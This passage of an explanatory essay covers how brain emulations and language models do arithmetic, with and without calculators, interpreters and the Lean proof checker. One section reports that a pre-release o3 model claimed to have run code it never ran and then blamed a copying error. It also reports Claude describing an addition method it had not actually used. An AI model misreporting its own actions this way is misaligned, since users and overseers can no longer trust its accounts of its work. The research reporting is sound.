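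Sotala considers a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. The divisible part of the work then grows while the sequential part stays about the same. For a digital mind, this might mean following more trains of thought or taking more into account in a decision, which should help with planning. More chips alone can't give an emulation this ability, because the brain it copies has a certain number of neurons connected in a certain way, and widening its attention would mean changing that design.

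### Rested copies

A faithful emulation of a brain gets tired and bored like the original. Bostrom contrasts brains, which tire after a few hours of work, with microprocessors, which don't. But an emulated mind could make more and more mistakes even if the chips running it worked for years.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way around this. The operators of an emulation save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it works best, when it's rested, alert and interested. For each short task, they start a new copy from that state and delete it when the task is done. Shulman thought this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the operators could let one copy learn the background, save its state again and start new copies from there for many short subtasks.

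This idea would help most with repetitive work. Suppose a clerk makes one slip in every 1,000 invoices when rested and three when tired. Over 5,000 invoices, copies restarted from the rested state would make about 5 slips, while a tired clerk would make about 15. Restarting would avoid the extra slips caused by fatigue, but the copies would still have less than a 1% chance of getting every invoice right.

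It also discards whatever the clerk learned on the job. A person who misreads one supplier's sevens as ones may notice after a few complaints, but every fresh copy would start out making the same mistake. The operators could correct one copy and save it, but somebody would have to notice the problem first.

The other drawback is the deletion of enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. Shulman expected many people to refuse to be copied on those terms, but some to accept, because they think of a copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a shared goal. He thought competition would favor groups of such copies, which he called superorganisms. Sotala mentions editing the emulation instead so that it doesn't get bored or tired. This would avoid the deletions, but somebody would have to know which changes remove fatigue without affecting anything else.

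On some tasks, a machine could improve on people in little except speed and cost. AI Impacts gives the example of writing down a phone number, which people already do almost perfectly. Their rare mistakes start to matter when the job is to write down five thousand phone numbers.

### Memory and self-modification

Bostrom says people can hold only about four or five items in mind at once, and he expects digital minds to have larger working memories. He also warns against comparing this limit directly with the size of a computer's memory. An emulation running on a machine with a trillion spare bytes could still lose track of a carried digit, because the machine uses its memory to store simulated neurons and the emulation has no way to write a digit there. Like Kurzweil, Bostrom expects digital minds to share what they learn, except for the first emulations, which would have no common format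 because each brain stores knowledge in its own way.

The remaining possibility is to change the emulation itself, which is easier to experiment on than a living brain because it is software. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area or making existing ones more excitable. Researchers could test thousands of altered copies and keep the best. But Sotala thinks self-improvement may be harder for uploads than for other digital minds, since a mind has to understand its own design to know which changes make sense. Hanson's comparison with porting explains why that understanding would be missing. Emulation is attractive because people can copy a brain without understanding all of it.

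A built-in sense for numbers could make the emulation's arithmetic exact. For planning, better methods may matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a report to the US president that says computers solved a benchmark production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. An emulation could use such an algorithm as an outside tool, as people do, but it would no longer be a copy of a person if the algorithm became part of its own thinking.

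### Does speed add up to a decisive advantage?

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines, Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a mind that only gets faster doesn't get more intelligent. Chalmers also doubts that brain emulation could by itself lead to greater-than-human intelligence, since a better emulation is only closer to the same brain. But fast emulations might find another way to reach greater-than-human intelligence.

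He describes an older argument for a "speed explosion", which goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If human-level machines take two years to design chips that are twice as fast, and then run on those chips themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, and the time needed to build the chips might slow it much earlier.

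The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument that each improvement in intelligence might be smaller than the last, so that the series approaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument concerned improvements of at least a fixed size, though he accepted that one could doubt whether they would continue. He added that even if minds did reach such a limit, speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence. His example was a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years.

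Five years is about 158 million seconds, so at a million-fold speed-up, hundreds of emulated physicists could do five years of thinking in a little over two and a half minutes. Enriching uranium would still take as long as before. Even so, the example is persuasive about what speed could do for research. It is less persuasive about accuracy, because the fast physicists would make as many algebra mistakes as the slow ones unless they spent some of the saved time on checking.

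Another commentator, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, objected that it's hard to distinguish more speed from more intelligence. Chalmers agreed that the instant Manhattan Project shows this. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms, then choosing which of them to call intelligence. The separation is easy to make for long multiplication, where a faster emulation takes the same 200 or so steps in less time, while a better algorithm needs fewer steps or gets fewer of them wrong.

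Chalmers thought that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate closely with the capacity to calculate and less closely with wisdom. But he warned that abilities that correlate in people may not do so in machines. An emulation would inherit the human pattern, so if the original person reasoned well but was bad at arithmetic, the emulation would be too.

John Danaher, a legal scholar, examined Sotala's list in a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He named the claim that future machines would have decisive advantages over people the "Decisive Advantage Thesis", and showed where two well-known arguments depend on it. The first argument is that machines will design better machines, which will design better ones again, and it requires them to beat people at every mental ability that such design needs. The second argument is that machines with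 hostile goals would probably bring disaster, which requires them to also be far more powerful than people.

Danaher found Sotala's case for the thesis reasonably strong, but he noted that some of the operations in intelligence may not divide among processors, which is Amdahl's problem again. He also questioned whether copies would cooperate perfectly, since even ants don't, and some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine.

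His more important point was that the advantages have to be "of the right kind" to support a given argument. An emulation that multiplies faster than any person does little for either argument, because people can already buy calculators that are faster still. A thousand fast copies of a good chip designer would support the arguments better, even if every copy still had to check its arithmetic.

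## Language models multiplying without tools

A language model learns arithmetic from text, whereas a brain emulation would inherit it from the person it copied. Language models already exist, so researchers can measure how well they do arithmetic. The models still get products wrong, even though the chips that run them multiply correctly billions of times a second.

### How exact chips produce wrong products

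Training gradually adjusts the numbers in a language model, called weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Nobody programs in a rule for multiplication. The weights may come to favor correct products because the training text contains many of them, but they can't store every answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so for nearly all of them the model depends on whatever approximate method its training has produced.

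If a language model's most probable answer to 99 × 55 is 5345 instead of 5445, the chip running it has still worked correctly. In Turing's terms, this is an error of conclusion rather than an error of functioning.

Another problem is that the model does a fixed amount of computation per token, set by its layers, which are stages of calculation that each use the previous stage's results. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by long multiplication takes four times as many single-digit products as multiplying two ten-digit numbers, but the model has the same number of layers for both.

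Carries make things worse because they connect digits that are far apart. The product 99 × 55 is small enough to work through column by column:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 × 5 = 45 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| Tens | 9 × 5 + 9 × 5 = 90 | 4 | 94 | 4 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 9 × 5 = 45 | 9 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Thousands | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

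The answer is 5445. A person starts at the right, but a language model normally writes from left to right, so it has to produce the 5 in the thousands place first. That digit is 5 only because the tens column carries 9 into the hundreds column. Without that carry, the hundreds column would add up to 45 and the answer would begin with a 4. In longer numbers, carries can reach all the way to the left, so changing the last digit of the question can change every digit of the answer. For example, 3 × 3333 is 9999, but 3 × 3334 is 10002.

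Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the same procedure as a formula. If *a* and *b* are the two numbers and the columns count from 0 at the right, then

total in column *k* = sum of all products *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from column *k* − 1

In long multiplication, the last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column. With two four-digit numbers, the answer's fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products.

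Language models' multiplication errors don't come from misreading the numbers. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplication problems as numerals, words, pictures and speech. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even when they multiplied poorly.

### What researchers found inside the models

Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Several teams have studied the points that represent numbers and repeatedly found circles and waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), reports that three mid-sized models arrange numbers on a helix, which is roughly a spiral staircase. Height on the staircase corresponds to a number's size, and the direction a step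 faces repeats at regular intervals, such as every ten steps.

The arrangement is useful for addition. On a dial with ten positions, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding the angles therefore gives the last digit of 6 + 9 without carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add in much this way, using a method they call the Clock algorithm.

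In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) prove that a system which stores numbers as waves can add by simple rotation, but to multiply it must do the equivalent of combining all the digits of one number with all the digits of the other. Models are much better at adding than at multiplying, as this result gives good reason to expect.

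Models also seem to process each place value separately. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes research by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Some of the models had these circuits even though they take in a number like 347 as a single token.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed account of a language model doing a single sum. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) follows 36 + 59 through a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and finds two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit. A fuller account in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread puts the estimate at about 92. The other path contains something like a lookup-table entry, which becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and leads to an answer ending in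 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The model also used the same lookup entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and the entry helped the model predict that year in a citation. When the researchers swapped it for the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The change shows that the entry affects the result rather than merely correlating with it. But Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what goes on in the model, even for short questions.

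The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found Claude using a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but learns to do arithmetic directly, without such help.

People are in a similar position, up to a point. Someone who adds 36 and 59 column by column can describe the columns accurately but has no idea how their neurons came up with 15 for 6 + 9. Anthropic makes the same comparison, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. But a person's description of the columns is usually true, while Claude described columns it hadn't used. So Hofstadter's picture of a thinker with no access to the level where it does sums fits this model rather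 well, and the model can't access its learned method any more than it can the chip's adder.

### The mistakes models make

Bolton and colleagues tested five models small enough to run on a laptop on 16,991 multiplication problems. These included every problem up to two digits by two digits and a random sample of longer ones, up to three digits by four. Each prompt contained only the two numbers and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room to write out intermediate steps.

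Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right, 18% of two-digit by three-digit, 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B did better, but got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right. For numbers of the same length, accuracy also tended to fall as the multiplication required more carries.

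The wrong answers were mostly close. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it nearly always had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. For 99 × 55, such a mistake might be 5425 or 5465 instead of 5445. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity, so a wrong digit chosen at random would match 44% of the time.

| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
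|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The circles may explain this. On a ten-position dial, an error of just over 18 degrees is enough to give the wrong digit, but a dial with only two positions, odd and even, still gives the right answer when the error is almost 90 degrees. A model that uses both could easily get the digit wrong and its parity right. But the effect is strong in only one of the five models and absent in the two that aren't Qwen models, so it probably doesn't hold for language models in general.

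In the largest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by exactly one, as one would expect if the model dropped carries or added extra ones. These results are little evidence about the strongest models, which get nearly all products of this size right without written working.

Larger models make recognizable carrying mistakes when the numbers are long enough, even in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of numbers 1 to 100 digits long and give only the answer. Without a tool, every model got noticeably worse as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

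Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model misaligned the columns by shifting one of the numbers sideways. The way text is split into tokens seems to be part of the cause. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

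The other kind involved what Bie and colleagues call close carries. A column that adds up to 9 shouldn't produce a carry and a column that adds up to 10 should, and the models sometimes confused the two. (Turing's machine was sloppier. It dropped a carry from a column that added up to 12.) The errors looked mostly independent of one another, like separate rolls of a die. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p* and a sum contains *n* of them, then

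chance of getting all the carries right = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In random sums, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a hundred-digit sum has about 19 close carries. A model that gets 1% of them wrong will get all 19 right about 83% of the time, but with a 5% error rate it will do so only about 38% of the time.

### Why ordinary training fails and what fixes it

Small models could be bad at multiplication because they are too small to do it, or because training never finds the right method. Bai and colleagues separated these possibilities by training tiny two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The models wrote the answer from right to left so that carries came in a convenient order.

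The model got under 1% of new problems right after ordinary training on 80,800 question-and-answer examples. A model with twelve layers did no better. Both quickly learned the digits at the two ends of the answer, which depend on few products of digits, but then stopped improving on the middle ones.

The researchers first trained the successful model on examples that included the written working. After each round, they removed a little more of it, until only the question and the answer were left. The two-layer model then got 100% of new problems right without writing any working. Bai and colleagues examined the model and found that the first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at the positions of earlier tokens, and the second layer collected the ones it needed.

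Bai and colleagues could also get a model to multiply accurately without any written working. They made it predict each column's total, including the carry, along with each digit of the answer, and the same two-layer design reached 99% accuracy. So the network had enough capacity from the start. Ordinary training hadn't taught it to connect distant digits, because such training rewards small improvements and the first few didn't lead in that direction. Size may still help somewhat. Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model with two billion weights reached 95% after ordinary training on multiplication.

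*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication requires connections between distant digits. If the digits sit in a two-dimensional grid, as they do on squared paper, each step uses only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers can multiply. The long-range connections come from laying the digits out in a single line of text. This is a fair point about multiplication, but language models read and write lines of text, so they still face the problem.

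Kreitner and colleagues instead changed how numbers enter the model. Their encoding, BitTokens, turns each number into a single token built from the binary digits a computer would normally use for it. With this encoding, a language model with 117 million weights, tiny by current standards, learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. The method is close to the remedy available for Hofstadter's program, which was to attach a plain binary number to the rich concept. All these fixes required somebody to know in advance that the model would have to multiply.

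### Letting the model write

The more common remedy is written working, which gives the model more computation and a place to store its carries. But writing out every step takes a lot of text. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a model to multiply this way. For 5847 × 2, the first digit alone takes about nine short statements, in which the model picks out the 7, multiplies it by 2, adds a carry of 0, checks whether 14 is at least 10, writes down the 4 and sets the new carry to 1. At that rate, a ten-digit by ten-digit product would need about 900 statements before the rows were added together.

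Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows why this makes answers longer. The paper's main task is like looking at 50 switches and deciding whether an even number are on. This is easy with a running tally but extremely hard for a network to learn to do in one step.

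The researchers first trained models on examples of which a quarter included the tally and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to imitate both. They were right when they wrote out the tally, but otherwise they guessed and were right half the time. Because answer-only examples were more common, the models' most likely response was an answer without the tally, so accuracy stayed at 50% when the researchers took that response.

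In a simplified version of the next stage, the model learns to imitate only its correct attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, 250 use the tally and are all correct, while 750 are guesses, of which 375 are correct. The tally now makes up 250 of the 625 correct attempts, or 40%. Its share rises to 57% after the second round and 73% after the third, because the odds in its favor double each round. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance level to 100% after a small amount of reinforcement learning, and responses grew from one step to fifty, although the reward did not favor longer answers. Tsilivis and colleagues report similar behavior in other settings, including small models they trained on multiplication.

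Kreitner and colleagues measured the benefit for much larger models using 500 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They counted an answer as right only if all of its first 15 significant digits were correct.

| Model | Right with little or no working | Right with long working | Tokens per problem with long working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
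| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

Every model gained, but models that wrote more weren't reliably more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most but was the least accurate, while another OpenAI model, GPT OSS 120B, got 87.2% right with only 1,820 tokens per problem. The instructions forbade calculators and code, but Kreitner and colleagues couldn't check whether the models that run on their makers' servers, including GPT-5 and both Geminis, used them anyway, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

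The content of the working matters as well as its length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced the working that four models had written for competition mathematics problems with filler before the models gave their answers. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting them, even though the shuffled text still contained the correct answer in at least a third of cases. Larger models solved more problems without working, but the share they could solve only with working stayed about the same.

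### What one calculation costs

Kreitner and colleagues conclude that models use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single difficult calculation. The top of that range comes from operations such as raising a number to a power, and multiplication took at most about 13,700. If a model produces 100 tokens a second, the times are:

5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 seconds

30,000 ÷ 100 = 300 seconds

In the ten-digit multiplication example, an ordinary processor took 3 nanoseconds and a person with a pencil took 300 seconds. The model is therefore between 17 billion and 100 billion times slower than the kind of chip it runs on. GPT-5 used an average of 8,749 tokens per product, which would take about 87 seconds, three or four times faster than the person.

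Multiplying this way also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and needs about two operations per weight. A product that takes 8,749 tokens then requires about 1.75 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the long multiplication has 200 steps, that is almost nine trillion operations per step, or almost nine times what the imaginary reasoner used to add two digits.

This is tolerable for one multiplication but not for a job that contains many. At GPT-5's rate, a thousand multiplications done one after another would take about 24 hours, and about 22 answers would be wrong. Kreitner and colleagues think token counts like these make long calculations infeasible for a model working this way. In practice, most people would give the model a calculator.

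### Compared with people

Language models have become much better at multiplying without tools. In 2023, when Nouha Dziri and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Faith and Fate*, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that most leading models now get more than 90% of these right with no written working. GPT-5.5 gets 98.5% of four-digit by four-digit products right, but the models still can't do five-digit ones.

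Balter and colleagues found a limit in about the same place. They measure a multiplication's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, which gives 16 for 99 × 55 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy was often close to zero once this measure passed 100. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports better results. Leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit numbers, but all of them failed at 15 digits. GPT-5 did far better when it could write at length, so scores from different tests are hard to compare without knowing how much the models could write.

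None of these studies gave the same problems to people, so the comparison with people is rough. Without paper, though, very few people could match GPT-5.5. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves keeping track of 16 partial products, several times what most people can hold in mind. The savant FC, a rare exception, can multiply numbers of that size in his head.

A person with paper easily beats a model that has to answer at once, because the written method works as well for five digits as for four. The contest is closer if both can write out their steps. To match GPT-5's 97.8% accuracy on ten-digit products at the first attempt, a person could make at most about one mistake in 9,000 steps. A careful bookkeeper might manage that, but most people wouldn't, and the model would finish first. Models newer than GPT-5 may well do better.

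Without calculators, the best models probably beat most people at multiplication, whether or not both may write out their steps. But the models are much slower and less exact than the hardware they run on, and multiplication isn't one of the things they do best without writing out steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares models' immediate answers with the time people need for the same questions, using 43 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-5.5 gets about half the questions right when they take people around three minutes. A person who needs 300 seconds for the 200 steps of a ten-digit multiplication would finish the 50 steps of a five-digit one in about 75 seconds, yet the five-digit one is already too hard for the model to answer immediately.

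## Language models with calculators, interpreters and proof checkers

Without tools, GPT-5 needed thousands of tokens to multiply two long numbers, but a model with a calculator needs only about thirty, enough to write the two numbers and a multiplication sign. Developers therefore often connect their models to a calculator or an interpreter, a program that runs code the model writes. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use such tools for larger calculations but still make mistakes.

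### One calculation, step by step

Suppose a factory packs 2,906 screws in each box and ships 48,317 boxes a day, except on the ten days a year it is closed. Someone asks a model how many screws the factory ships in a 365-day year.

The model first has to recognize that a question needs a calculation. It then translates the question into code, such as 2906 * 48317 * (365 - 10). The computer returns 49845266710, which the model has to read and report correctly.

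| Step | What can go wrong | Does the tool prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the need | The model guesses instead | No |
| Translate into code | The code answers a different question | Only if the code fails to run |
| Run the code | Rounding, or running out of time | Almost always |
| Read the result | The model ignores or misreads it | No |
| Report the result | The model miscopies a digit or gives the wrong unit | No |

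If the model leaves out the parentheses, the computer subtracts the ten last and returns 51,249,358,720. The computer has calculated the expression correctly, but the expression is wrong, and the result is about 1.4 billion screws too high. The interpreter would report an error if the code broke the programming language's rules, but this line doesn't break any.

Running the code is the reliable step, with some exceptions. Python handles whole numbers exactly but normally stores decimals with limited precision, so it gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004.

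The calculator helps mainly by reducing the number of steps the model can get wrong. If the model does each of its four steps correctly 99% of the time and the computer makes no mistakes, then

0.99⁴ = 96.1%

A model that worked through the 200 steps of a ten-digit multiplication with the same error rate per step would be right only about 13% of the time. With a calculator, it does much better but still gets about one answer in 25 wrong.

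### Where the mistakes happen

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models without a calculator, with instructions to use one, and with the choice left to the model. One task was to square 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits, which most models could hardly ever do unaided. With the calculator, four models got almost all the squares right. The score of one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B rose almost exactly in line with the number of calculator calls it could make. It got 20% right when it could use the calculator on 20% of the problems, 38% at 40%, 76% at 80%, and 95% with no limit.

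Other models had the calculator but didn't always use it when it would have helped. Mistral Small 3.1 could solve 656 of the squares only with the calculator, but when using it was optional, the model skipped it on 305 of them. GPT-5.5 also skipped many helpful calculator calls on word problems with large numbers.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict, from the numbers inside a model, whether the model needed help. For most of the models they tested, these predictions were more accurate than the model's own statements. So the models contained useful information about their own limits but didn't make good use of it.

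Models also call tools when they don't need them. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models call a tool 19.8% of the time when none of the available tools is relevant to the question, and open-source models do so up to 37.5% of the time. An unnecessary calculator call is usually harmless, but it adds a result that the model can misuse.

Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model that Wu and colleagues tested, called the calculator for all 1,000 squares and got every one wrong. On the word problems, using the calculator corrected 10 of its answers but made 219 correct answers wrong. The larger models seldom had this trouble with plain multiplication.

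Translation is harder to get right, and it matters for much stronger models too. Google's Gemma 3 27B got practically every plain multiplication right with the calculator but only 56% of the word problems, although it used the calculator on 94% of them. The arithmetic was equally easy for the calculator in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from working out what to calculate. (The models could write only 512 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning, so the 56% may be unfairly low.)

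*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) separates the two kinds of error using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 4 and 3 and a target of 97, one solution is 25 × 4 − 3. The model made frequent arithmetic mistakes with both three and four numbers. With four, it also failed much more often to find a way to reach the target, and a calculator can't prevent those failures.

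The model also has to choose how to use the tool. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes using code as a calculator from writing a program that carries out the whole method, and attributes many failures to choosing the wrong one. For example, a calculator is little help in counting the Friday the 13ths in a century, but a short program can check all 1,200 months.

A sensible precaution is to check whether the result is plausible. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) includes an instruction for the model to compare the program's output with its own knowledge and independent reasoning. For the factory, 3,000 screws times 50,000 boxes times 350 days is 52.5 billion, so a result of 500 million would clearly be wrong. But the estimate wouldn't expose the missing parentheses, because the wrong answer is closer to 52.5 billion than the right answer is.

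### Scores with and without code

Tools help much less when calculation is only a small part of the task. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems, once with an interpreter and once without. They chose problems that code can help with but can't fully solve.

| Model | Right without code | Right with code |
|---|---|---|
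| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% |

Newer models have since overtaken all seven, so the scores are out of date, but the size of the gains is more interesting. The average gain of 5.5 percentage points is tiny compared with the gain from using a calculator to square long numbers, and one model got slightly worse.

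With code available, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logic errors and unjustified assumptions. For example, when asked for the smallest value of a formula, a model might have the computer try thousands of values and report the lowest result, without showing that no other value gives a lower one. When both versions reached the right answer, GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning of the version without code by 52.4% to 47.6%. I wouldn't make much of this, since the gap is small and the judge was itself a language model.

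### Calculations that never happened

A model can also claim to have used a tool when it hasn't. For *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model couldn't run code in these tests, but it often claimed it had. In one conversation, it gave a large number and said it had confirmed with a program that the number was prime. It wasn't, and when the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the mistake to a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside the chat.

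A model can write "I ran this in Python" without having run any code, because the sentence is ordinary text rather than a request to run code. Transluce suggested several causes, including that o3 couldn't see its earlier written working once it had replied, so it had no record to consult when users asked how it had reached an answer.

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong in a similar way, but researchers had to look inside the model to discover this. False claims about tools are much easier to catch because the surrounding software can record every request, though a user who sees only the final reply doesn't have that record.

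Hofstadter expected an intelligent program with a calculator to be about as fallible as a person with one. The evidence supports his main point, since a calculator removes arithmetic errors but leaves the others. He doesn't seem to have considered that the program might sincerely report using a calculator it doesn't have.

### Proof checkers

A calculator can't detect a mistake in the question it receives. A proof checker helps in a different way, by testing the finished answer.

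Mathematicians wanted proof-checking programs long before language models could write proofs. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes how, in 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that grocers stack oranges as tightly as possible. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales wanted to remove the remaining doubt, so he started a project in 2003 to have a computer check every step, and it was completed in 2014.

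The best-known proof checker today is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. One large part of Lean translates what the author wrote into very simple logical steps, and a small part called the kernel checks those steps. Mistakes in the large part are not very dangerous, because the kernel checks its output.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, so their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. If the author writes 2(*m* + *n* + 1) by mistake, the kernel rejects the step because it does not follow from the rules of algebra. The kernel applies the same check whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model.

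The checker keeps bad proofs from being accepted, and a model can use its rejections to correct its work, but the model still has to find a valid proof. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a test of 200 graduate-level proofs, found that models that ran more code while writing a proof tended to succeed more often, though the correlation was modest. GPT-5 did well with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and did badly. Some models got stuck searching for theorems that don't exist.

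### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely connected to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

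Without a checker, nobody would have much reason to believe a proof of that length. Suppose a model gets only one line in a million wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 17 million lines are right is then

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 24 million. People couldn't realistically find the errors by reading, either. At five seconds a line, one reader would need more than two and a half years without sleep.

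The checker changes this because it rejects every faulty step, and the model can try again. Mistakes take up time, but they don't end up in the finished proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the day after its release. One of the independent checkers needed 28 minutes, Xataka reports.

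Hofstadter's remark about calculators therefore doesn't extend to every tool. A fallible reasoner with a strict checker can be far more reliable than the reasoner alone, if the checker can test everything that matters about the answer. Proofs are unusually suitable for this because whether a step follows from the previous ones depends only on fixed rules. The factory question is less suitable because, although a computer can check the multiplication, somebody has to understand the English sentence to know that the factory closes for ten days.

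### What a checked proof leaves open

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that somebody says Lean has verified. Xataka lists them:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Computers can answer the second and third questions. The first is harder, because a checker has no access to what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a formal version accidentally counted every odd number as prime, the proof would be trivial, because any even number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1), and both parts are odd. Lean would accept this proof, but the actual conjecture would remain unproven.

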